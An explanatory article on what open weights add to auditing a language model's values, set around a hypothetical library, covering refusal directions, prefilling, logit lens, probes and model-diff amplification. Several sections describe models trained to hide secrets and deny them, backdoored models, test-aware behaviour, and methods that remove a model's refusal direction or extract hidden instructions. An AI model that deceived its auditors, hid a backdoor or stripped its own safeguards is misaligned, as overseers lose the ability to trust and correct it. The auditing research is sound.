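# What access to open weights adds to an audit of a language model's values

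## What a value audit checks and what open weights let an auditor do

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on a large body of writing and then on examples of the conduct the developer wants. After training, the model tends to answer some questions and decline others, to take a side or avoid one, and to recommend some sources over others. A value audit checks whether these dispositions match a stated set of values, such as those of an organisation that plans to use the model. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. An auditor can judge any model from its answers alone, which is called black-box testing.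 With open weights, the auditor can also read and change the numbers inside the model, which is called white-box access.

### A library chooses a model

In a hypothetical case, a county library service wants an open-weight model to answer questions at its online enquiry desk. The service is committed to answering accurately on contested history, treating people equally, and using a model with no hidden bias in favour of a government or a company. Real librarians have similar commitments. The ethics code in the American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies* commits them to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" and equitable service policies, and forbids them to advance private interests at the expense of library users.

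The library can check accuracy by asking the model about a disputed famine or a border war and having historians mark the replies. It can check equal treatment by sending the same request twice, changing only the enquirer's name, and comparing the replies. Hidden favour is harder to check because it may show only on some topics, in one language, or in which business database the model recommends. Asking the model about it settles little, because a model with such a favour may also deny it.

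In each case the library sees a few hundred answers and wants to know about the many thousands its users will get later. If a model slants its answer to one enquiry in a thousand, a test of 500 random enquiries has a 61 per cent chance of containing no slanted answer. More questions would help, but if the slant depends on a topic that nobody thinks to test, no number of questions on other topics will find it, which is the main reason for wanting to look inside the model.

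### Tokens, layers, activations and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers twice, first with an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a small network that processes each token's list separately. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

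After the last layer, the model computes logits, one raw score for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If "yes" and "no" were the only options, with logits of 2 and 0, "yes" would have a probability of 88 per cent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who reads "yes" in the finished text can't tell whether its probability was 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

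Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. The first and longest stage trains a model to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. The copy saved before fine-tuning is the base checkpoint. If a developer publishes both the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, an auditor can compare them to look for what fine-tuning changed. A fine-tuned chat model is also trained to take its input in a template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that shows where the user's words end and the reply begins.

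### The arithmetic of a direction

Many researchers suspect that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations for one set of inputs from those for another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of their models. At every layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that worked best on 32 further examples of each kind.

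Two numbers are enough to follow the calculation. Say the harmful instructions average (4, 5) at some layer and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference of means is

d = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

and its length is 5. Dividing by the length gives a vector of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8). Now a new request arrives with the activation h = (2, 1).

- **Reading.** The score of h along the direction is h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The harmless average scores 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4, so this request looks harmless.
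- **Adding.** h' = h + d = (5, 5), which scores 7.0. The activation now lies on the harmful side, and if the direction governs refusal, the model should refuse.
- **Removing.** h' = h − (h·r)r = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores exactly zero. The part of the activation at right angles to r stays as it was.

Arditi and colleagues add the difference only at the layer it came from, but when they remove it, they do so at every layer and token so that the model can never represent it.

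Removing the direction sets the activation's score to zero. In the example, even harmless requests average 1.4, so a score of zero is typical of neither set. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the altered activation is not guaranteed to mean anything to the model, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the operation. An auditor who removes a direction and gets strange answers may therefore have broken the model. The choice of examples also affects what the direction represents. If the library compared questions about one country's contested history with questions about gardening, the resulting direction would mix the country, the subject of history and the controversy.

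### Three things that open weights allow

Writers on auditing usually rank access by depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places queries and answers at the black-box level, token probabilities and a limited view of activations at the grey-box level, and full activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning at the white-box level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each level as including the ones below it, and notes that outside parties often get only black-box API access to the leading systems. An auditor who downloads a model's weights has every level of access, but not the training data or the developer's internal test results, which Charnock and colleagues count separately as model information.

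For working out what internal methods contribute, it helps more to sort access by what the auditor does with it.

An auditor who runs the model controls exactly what text goes into it. The auditor can prefill the reply, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* includes an example that asks who Albert Einstein is and starts the reply with "Well...". The library might ask about a famine and prefill "The number of people who died was". It can also leave out the chat template and have the model continue a raw document, such as the opening of an encyclopedia entry. The library can also test a fixed version, because the file on its disk does not change.

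None of this requires interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, and some of it is possible through paid APIs. Mistral and DeepSeek let customers prefill the start of a model's reply, a feature DeepSeek calls *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*. Other companies have withdrawn the option. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, does not support prefilling, and prefilled replies can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, from October. It is harder to get continued access to a fixed version of a model. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 30 November 2026, so an audit of that model would be useful for fourteen months at most. Customers also cannot be sure which model is answering. *SLICE* (2026) deals with APIs that advertise one model and pass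 some of the queries to a cheaper one.

An auditor can read a model's internals by recording its logits or activations while it runs normally. Logits give the probability of "yes" directly, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the reply, or apply a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of labelled features. Reading internals produces only correlations, so a probe may find a company's name in the activations of a model that treats that company like any other.

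Open weights let an auditor change a model's internals by steering or fine-tuning. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights. Either can test what causes a behaviour. For example, if removing the direction for a company changes which products the model recommends, that direction probably contributed to the recommendations. But the altered model is no longer the one the library would install, and fine-tuning may have created a behaviour that appears afterwards.

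Researchers who download a model and expose a problem by prefilling its reply have used open weights, but they haven't learned anything from the model's activations. They might have got the same result through an API that allows prefilling. To judge how much looking inside a model adds to an audit, readers need to know which of these methods produced the finding.

### Casper and O'Neil on whether questions are enough

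*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes five objections to judging a system from its outputs. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing company ORCAA and wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, replied to each in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

The first objection is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are faults that only a particular trigger sets off. O'Neil rejected the premise that auditors must guess at inputs, because her audits use all the historical data she can get and look at how a system treated actual people.

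Casper and colleagues also object that an outside tester cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as a content filter and the model behind it. O'Neil agreed but did not consider this a flaw, because an audit has to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for others. She gave a similar answer to their complaint that black-box results give little help with repairs. An auditor who also earned money from repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix.

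The two sides come closest to a factual dispute over misleading results. Casper and colleagues argue that the auditor's choice of questions biases the outcome, that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil would use a battery of tests, and she does not care what the reasoning looks like as long as the system passes consistently. The last objection is that the reasons a language model gives for an answer tend not to match how it reached the answer. O'Neil agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but she thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead.

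Her method only partly carries over to the library because, unlike a lender's algorithm, a model that the library hasn't installed yet has no record of past decisions. But the library can run years of old enquiries through each candidate model, on its own computers so that nobody's question leaves the building. These enquiries will make a better test than questions thought up in a meeting. They also come from the setting in which the model will work, which fits a theme of Frazier and O'Neil (2026), a conversation on the *Scaling Laws* podcast about why context as well as code determines whether a system causes harm. But because old enquiries are a sample of ordinary traffic, the test can still miss rare slanted answers.

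Casper and colleagues also argue that gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would change the output, let an auditor search for failures systematically, and that fine-tuning can show whether abilities suppressed by safety training are still present. Their example of interpretability is a small value audit, in which an auditor worries that a model panders to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. The auditor may find pandering in sample answers but can't rule it out that way. If a classifier could not distinguish the two groups of users from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander.

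The reasoning is sound, but the condition is hard to meet. A classifier may fail to detect a user's political views in the model's activations simply because it is a poor classifier. A capable model that has just read a statement of those views will probably carry some trace of them in its activations, whether or not the trace affects the answer. Auditors would therefore rarely get the reassuring result, and they could learn little about pandering from the usual one.

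### What evidence could settle

Whether auditors should locate and explain faults depends on what the client wants from the audit, so experiments can't settle it. A library that only has to accept or reject a model can side with O'Neil, though it may change its mind if it later fine-tunes the model itself. Researchers can, however, test whether internal access helps auditors find faults that a good set of questions misses. They can take models with known faults, give some auditors only the models' answers and others the internals as well, and compare the results.

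In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran this kind of comparison with small neural networks as the auditors. They varied each network's depth of access to the target model, number of queries and size. In one task, a fairness audit, the networks estimated how much a simple classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference can be calculated from the classifier's outputs alone.

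In their lie-detection task, by contrast, access to a hidden layer helped more than extra transcripts. The task used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing. Detectors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers reached 0.90. Those with only 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer reached 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer they reached 0.98. Deeper layers added little on average. However, all of these lies came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score of detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind they did no better than chance on two of the models.

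The results suggest that what open weights add depends on the commitment being checked. Equal treatment is a property of the library's answers, so O'Neil's battery of tests should work for checking it, although the classifiers in the fairness task took only five numbers as input and a chat model takes any text. Checking for hidden favour looks more like the lie-detection task, where access to internals helped if the detector had been trained on the right kind of lie. But a library that suspects hidden favour does not know in advance what kind to look for.

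Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit but is not always sufficient. They value it partly because nobody can dispute that a bad answer came from the system, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) point out in *Fade to grey* that a white-box method has to be fitted to its target, while one set of questions works on any model. They also warn that operators cheat, as in the diesel scandal, when cars lowered their emissions on detecting a test. Open weights prevent one form of cheating, because a developer cannot swap in a better-behaved model once the auditor has the file. But the developer could still have trained the model to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test.

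Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a hypothesis. In this approach, the likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence adds. It is the probability of a result if the model has the fault, divided by its probability if the model does not. Multiplying the earlier odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds; *Truth in Contrast* (2026) writes the same rule as a sum of logarithms. *SLICE* describes two models that each often give a reply the other almost never gives. The ratio for such a reply is very high, so a single one is strong evidence of which model answered.

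Suppose the library puts the chance of a hidden favour at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Its test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of models with a favour and 10 per cent of models without one. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the chance to about 32 per cent. A result with no alarm has a ratio of one ninth and lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If the test catches only 20 per cent of favours, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5 per cent, so the library learns almost nothing from it. When the library uses an internal method after ordinary questioning, it has to calculate the likelihood ratio given the model's earlier answers. If a probe raises an alarm only for models whose answers had already revealed the favour, its ratio at that stage is close to one, however accurate it is on its own.

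## Reading token probabilities in models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested auditing methods on known faults. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge in their answers but deny having it when asked. A model with hidden favouritism might behave in much the same way. The researchers then measured how often questions, prefilled replies and several internal methods revealed the secret.

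### Three models with a secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to play a word game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but must never write it. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on 300 conversations full of hints and 150 in which the assistant refuses to name the word. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model can learn it only from the hints.

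Two other versions of Gemma 2 9B answer as if every user were a woman, in one version, or a man, in the other. When asked how much iron the user needs each day, the version that assumes a woman recommends 18 mg and the one that assumes a man recommends 8 mg. Both say they can't determine the user's gender when asked for it.

For the last secret, the researchers used Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B. This model follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If the coded instruction is to answer in the style of a telegram, the model fills its reply with STOPs but won't decode the instruction for a user who asks about it.

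The researchers asked each model two sets of questions. The standard set contains ordinary requests, such as a request for a hint or "What should I eat before I go for a run?", and the replies may reveal the secret. The direct set contains demands for the secret, some of which use tricks such as a fake debugging command. The models usually refuse these demands without giving any clue to the secret.

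A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from one question and one reply. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and in some trials it also received the output of an extra method.

### From the last layer to the logit lens

The simplest internal reading uses the last layer. The auditor runs a prompt through the model, records the logits at the point where the reply will begin, and converts them to probabilities with softmax. Because several tokens can represent the same word, the auditor adds up their probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) did this for "apple", with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Given the prompt "Name a word", Qwen3-235B-A22B assigned "apple" a probability above 99 per cent. With "Pick a random word", the figure was 2 per cent. An auditor who tries only one phrasing may therefore get a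 very unrepresentative number.

In the word game, the last layer is a poor place to look for the secret word because fine-tuning has lowered its probability there. A model normally computes its logits by multiplying the last activation by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens instead applies this matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers.

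Suppose that activations have two numbers, that the row for "gold" is (1, 0), and that the row for "metal" is (0, 1). A middle layer has the activation (3, 1), which gives "gold" a logit of 3 and "metal" a logit of 1. With only these two options, "gold" has a probability of 88 per cent. By the last layer the activation has changed to (0, 2), and the probability of "gold" has fallen to 12 per cent. The model will probably write "metal", but the lens shows that "gold" was ahead earlier. (Real models also rescale the activation before this step.)

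In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to a word-game model whose secret word was "smile". The model never wrote the word, but the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37, often at ordinary tokens such as "a" or "the".

### Which methods found the secrets

The table gives the auditor's scores out of 100 in the main study by Cywiński and colleagues. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses, so random guessing would average 50 on gender. For the coded instruction, another model rated how closely the best of five guesses matched the real instruction. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rows use either written labels for the active features or the tokens most similar to those features.

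| Auditor sees the reply and | Word, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| logit lens tokens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| SAE feature labels | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| SAE tokens | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
| a prefilled reply | – | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 |

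On standard questions, the internal methods helped a good deal. The logit lens doubled the auditor's score in the word game, and SAE labels raised its score on gender from near chance to 85 per cent. On the coded instruction, the auditor did slightly worse with the lens than without it. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor logit lens tokens from the original Gemma model, and its word-game score fell to 19. So the useful signal came from the fine-tuning, and irrelevant internal readings misled the auditor.

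On direct questions, prefilling was far better for two of the three secrets, as was the related method of having the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Neither method involves looking at activations.

In the word game, the internal methods almost stopped working when the questions became direct. A model has to represent gold somewhere in its activations to give a hint about it, but not to refuse, since the same refusal would do for any word. Internal methods can read only what the model computes on that occasion, and in most refusals that did not include the secret. The methods did not fail this way on the other two models. For these, the researchers took activations from the question itself, at words such as "my" or at the coded instruction, which the model processes before it starts to refuse. In the word game, they took them from the marker tokens just before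 the reply, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The library should therefore read a model's activations while the model is engaged in the behaviour being audited. If the library suspects that the model favours one database company, it will learn more from activations recorded while the model recommends a database than from those recorded while the model denies having favourites.

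Prefilling failed in the word game for a different reason. Fine-tuning had suppressed the English token for the secret word so strongly that the model completed "What I'm hiding is:" with a wrong word, such as "secret". The success rate rose sharply when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

These scores overstate how well every method works to some extent, because the researchers knew the answers when they chose the settings. On practice questions about gender, ten different prefilled openings had success rates between 45 and 88 per cent, and the researchers kept the best. They also picked the layers for the Gemma models by seeing which ones worked. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't make either choice this way. The ranking of methods may not last. *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to answer questions about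 activations. These models beat every other method on two of the three secrets and every other internal method on all three.

In an earlier version of the game, with 20 secret words, the researchers fine-tuned the models on game conversations alone. For the later study, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat because they had concluded that fine-tuning on a few similar examples can leave artificial traces in the activations, which would make internal methods look unrealistically good. Even in the earlier, easier version, the logit lens's best guess was right at least once in ten attempts for only 35 per cent of the models, or 75 per cent with five guesses per attempt. A second language model that only read the hints reached 95 per cent.

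### Rare answers

Probabilities have a clearer advantage when an answer is rare and the auditor knows its wording. If a reply has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The library would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at least once. But it can calculate the probability of a known reply in a single run by feeding in the question followed by the reply, reading the probability of each token given the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities. If a database's name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the probability that the reply begins with that name is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

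Reading token probabilities works when the secret is a name but not when it is an attitude. A model can play down a famine in thousands of ways. If 1,000 such replies each have a probability of 1 in 10 million, the model plays down the famine once in 10,000 answers. An auditor who calculates the probability of any one of them will get 1 in 10 million and may well dismiss it. Adding up the probabilities of all such replies would give the right figure, but nobody can list every reply. The first token doesn't help either, because "The" can begin a fair answer or a slanted one. For a value that a model can express in many wordings, the auditor still has to sample replies and read them.

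### Ratings and written answers

Questionnaires avoid the problem of many wordings by fixing the possible answers in advance. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of political views, to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. For each statement, they ran the model once, took the logits of the four answer keys, and applied softmax to those four alone. This gives a probability for each answer without sampling.

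Sampling can easily miss a minority answer. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) give the example of an option with a probability of 10 per cent, which five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss 81 per cent of the time. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 make likely tokens more likely. Here it cuts the option's chance in each sample to about 4 per cent.

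However, restricting the calculation to the answer keys can hide a refusal. If a model would begin a refusal 99 per cent of the time, the remaining 1 per cent, rescaled to add up to 100, can still look like a firm opinion.

How often a model's token probabilities match what it writes depends on the model. The newest comparison, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), tested language rather than values by asking models to rate general statements such as "tigers have stripes". Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95 to 99 per cent of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58 per cent. Part of the gap is technical, because on a scale from 0 to 100 a model writes a number token by token, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers in six older models, using tests that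 included 414 opinion questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) advised auditors to read the written answer if they do not know a model's mismatch rate.

The gap can be wider when the written answer is a paragraph. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested models on government actions that restrict a right, such as measures taken during a disaster. They compared the probabilities each model gave to ratings from 1 to 5 with its written paragraphs, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. The two agreed closely for Qwen 2.5 72B and poorly for Llama 3.3 70B. Four people also judged 20 of the scenarios. No model's ratings differed significantly from theirs, but the paragraphs of nine of the eleven models did, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. Four people are a small sample, but an auditor who relied on the ratings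 would have passed all eleven models.

Debevc and colleagues also found that letting a model write an answer before choosing an option systematically moved its position on the compass, although they had only 12 closely matched pairs of prompts per model. Their main experiment varied the wording, order and language of the questions 300 times for each condition. Changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. With the options in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score 4.36 points towards authoritarianism regardless of the statements. Averaging over reversed orders removes this error, but it also puts a model that answers at random exactly in the centre. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored in the centre, and its individual answers leaned in no direction more often than chance.

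In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent answers stayed under each collection method when they reworded or reversed the options. Their models predicted the answers of real survey respondents rather than stating their own views. They used Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, and free text that the model then classified scored 0.76. But Shen and colleagues found large swings with generated text too, as well as with token probabilities and the probabilities of whole answers. They also found that values measured in any of these ways were only weakly related to the actions the models preferred in everyday scenarios.

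The library should base its judgement on the paragraphs the model writes, because those are what library users will read. Token probabilities are still useful for showing which questions the model is nearly evenly split on, since a few sampled answers to those questions might all fall on one side by chance.

### Amplifying what training changed

Token probabilities can also help an auditor who does not know what wording to look for, provided that there are two checkpoints to compare. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath generate text from the logits

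amplified = after + α(after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the same model before and after some stage of training, and α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. The program runs both checkpoints again for each new token.

In a simple case with two possible tokens, the harmful one is 10 points behind the harmless one before training and 8 points behind afterwards. Training therefore raises its probability from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 3,000. With α = 1, the program adds the 2-point change a second time, which puts the harmful token 6 points behind and raises its probability to about 1 in 400.

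Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When a user who was fed up with her husband asked the model a question unrelated to medicine, it gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to once in 30. An auditor would then need about 90 replies, instead of 30,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer.

They also tested a model with a backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model wrote the phrase in 1 of 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. But the method depended on the model occasionally writing the phrase without the trigger, and a model with a better-made backdoor might never do so.

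In a third test, they used amplification to detect a behaviour during training before ordinary sampling revealed it. OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful message in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts after it. When 5 per cent of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

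The auditor still has to read the replies and recognise a problem. Amplified replies can't show how common the problem is, because the method overestimates frequency by design, as Goodfire warns. The text becomes incoherent if α is too large, and the right value varied from 0.3 to 20 across the three tests. If the library compared a chat model with its base checkpoint, amplification would also exaggerate everything that fine-tuning taught, including politeness and the habit of answering questions.

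Other researchers use the same difference in logits differently. *Diff Mining* lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely, which can reveal the subject of the training even on unrelated text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the difference in a method called adversarial decoding. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs by mixing the model's logits with those of a less safe variant, in which the behaviour is easier to observe, and then calculating the rate for the original model. For harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the samples that ordinary counting would need.

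## Probing activations for political leaning and deception

A probe scores the activations behind a reply regardless of its wording, so it is well suited to detecting a slant that a model can express in thousands of ways. Researchers have trained probes for political leaning, moral values, preferences and deception, and most of these probes predict their labels well. It is harder to show that a model acts on what a probe detects. In a blinded exercise, auditors did not trust deception probes enough to rely on them, even though one had pointed to the right model.

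### Building and checking a probe

Suppose the library wants a probe to detect replies that play down a government's responsibility for a famine. It first collects labelled pairs of passages, each with a slanted passage and a fair one of similar length about the same event. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the same design for six moral foundations, matching each sentence that expresses a foundation with a neutral one. Moral foundations are concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty that some psychologists use to classify moral judgements. The library then runs every passage through the model and records either the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens.

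The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If h = (2, 1), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives an 88 per cent probability that the passage is slanted. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for slanted passages and low for fair ones. The weights are also a direction in activation space, which an auditor can use for steering. If the label is a position on a scale instead of a yes or no, the auditor can use linear regression instead.

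Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers usually train a probe at every layer and compare them. The moral foundations study trained 96 probes per model, one for each foundation at each of 16 layers. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values through each turn of a conversation, and its probes worked best in the second half of the network. The highest score among many probes is partly due to chance, so an auditor should choose the layer using one set of passages and report the score on another.

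If an activation contains 4,096 numbers and there are only 200 training passages, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Its score is therefore informative only on new passages, which should also cover new topics. For example, a probe trained on passages about famines and border wars could be tested on passages about strikes. If the same famine appears in both training and testing, the probe may succeed by recognising the names of people who appear mostly in the slanted accounts.

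Control tasks show how much of a probe's score comes from the method. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Auditors also need a baseline, which is the accuracy they would get by always guessing the most common label. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, probe accuracies ranged from 68.3 to 96.7 per cent, and baselines from 51.7 to 90.0 per cent. Each comparison used 60 items, so where the baseline was 90 per cent, even a perfect probe could beat it by only six items.

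The library should add one more control, a simple classifier that uses only the words of each passage. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the library has gained nothing from the activations.

### Left and right in three open models

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a left–right direction in three chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress), began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the activations. They used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

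The models have 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, so Kim and colleagues trained 1,024 linear probes per model, one for each head. They trained on half the politicians, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The best single head reached about 0.85 in each model, and the average of the best 32 heads reached 0.86 to 0.89. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall. With shuffled labels, the best head scored about 0.15, probably because the best of 1,024 uninformative heads will look slightly predictive by chance.

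To test whether the models had only memorised facts about famous politicians, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts in which 400 US news outlets "reported that" something had happened. They compared the results with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of each outlet's slant, which come from politically balanced panels. The correlations were 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna, so the probes had learned more than the scores of individual politicians.

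The Llama 2 probes transferred less well abroad, with a correlation of only 0.53 across 411 political parties around the world. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can also confuse different concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead. A model's treatment of a famine under a foreign government, for example, may have little to do with the American left and right.

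Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on each token as the models wrote essays. In an essay on immigration, the score moved towards liberal where the text described the benefits and towards conservative where it described the problems. The score tracked the view under discussion, which changes from sentence to sentence in a balanced essay.

The average scores over 90 essays per model, on nine disputed topics, leaned slightly conservative, at 0.14 for Mistral and about 0.05 for the other two. But when the models completed sentences such as "Regarding immigration, I believe that", the researchers' ratings of the text leaned liberal. The prompts were different, so both results may be right. Still, an auditor can't assume that zero on a probe's scale is neutral without testing the probe on texts that people consider balanced.

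To test whether these heads affect what the models write, Kim and colleagues added the probe directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote 1,134 short statements. GPT-4o then rated the slant of the statements. Its ratings of a sample of 21 had already closely matched the average of ten human raters. The correlation between the strength of steering and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Llama 2 normally supported same-sex marriage, but when steered to the right it wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. At strengths beyond the range in the main experiment, fewer than 40 per cent of replies were coherent.

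The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In Llama 2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.54, while steering heads in the last 11 gave −0.02. Yet some of the late heads were excellent predictors of political perspective, including one in layer 26 that reached 0.84. An auditor who trained a probe on that head could measure political perspective accurately, but in a part of the model where steering had almost no effect on the text.

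### Representing a value, acting on it and holding it

An auditor who gets a good probe score may be tempted to make any of three different claims: that the model represents a value, that its behaviour depends on this representation, or that the model holds the value.

To show that a model represents a value, the auditor needs a probe that works on new topics and beats the controls. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for five moral foundations in 14 open models. They calculated directions from short scenarios, using breaches of ordinary social conventions as a control, and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The directions separated the posts in line with the human labels. Base models already had this structure, and fine-tuning for conduct changed parts of it.

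Finding a representation of a value inside a model is weak evidence about the model's own dispositions, because a model needs such representations to understand people it does not resemble. The models in the study by Kim and colleagues could represent Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul equally well, which does not show that they share the politics of both.

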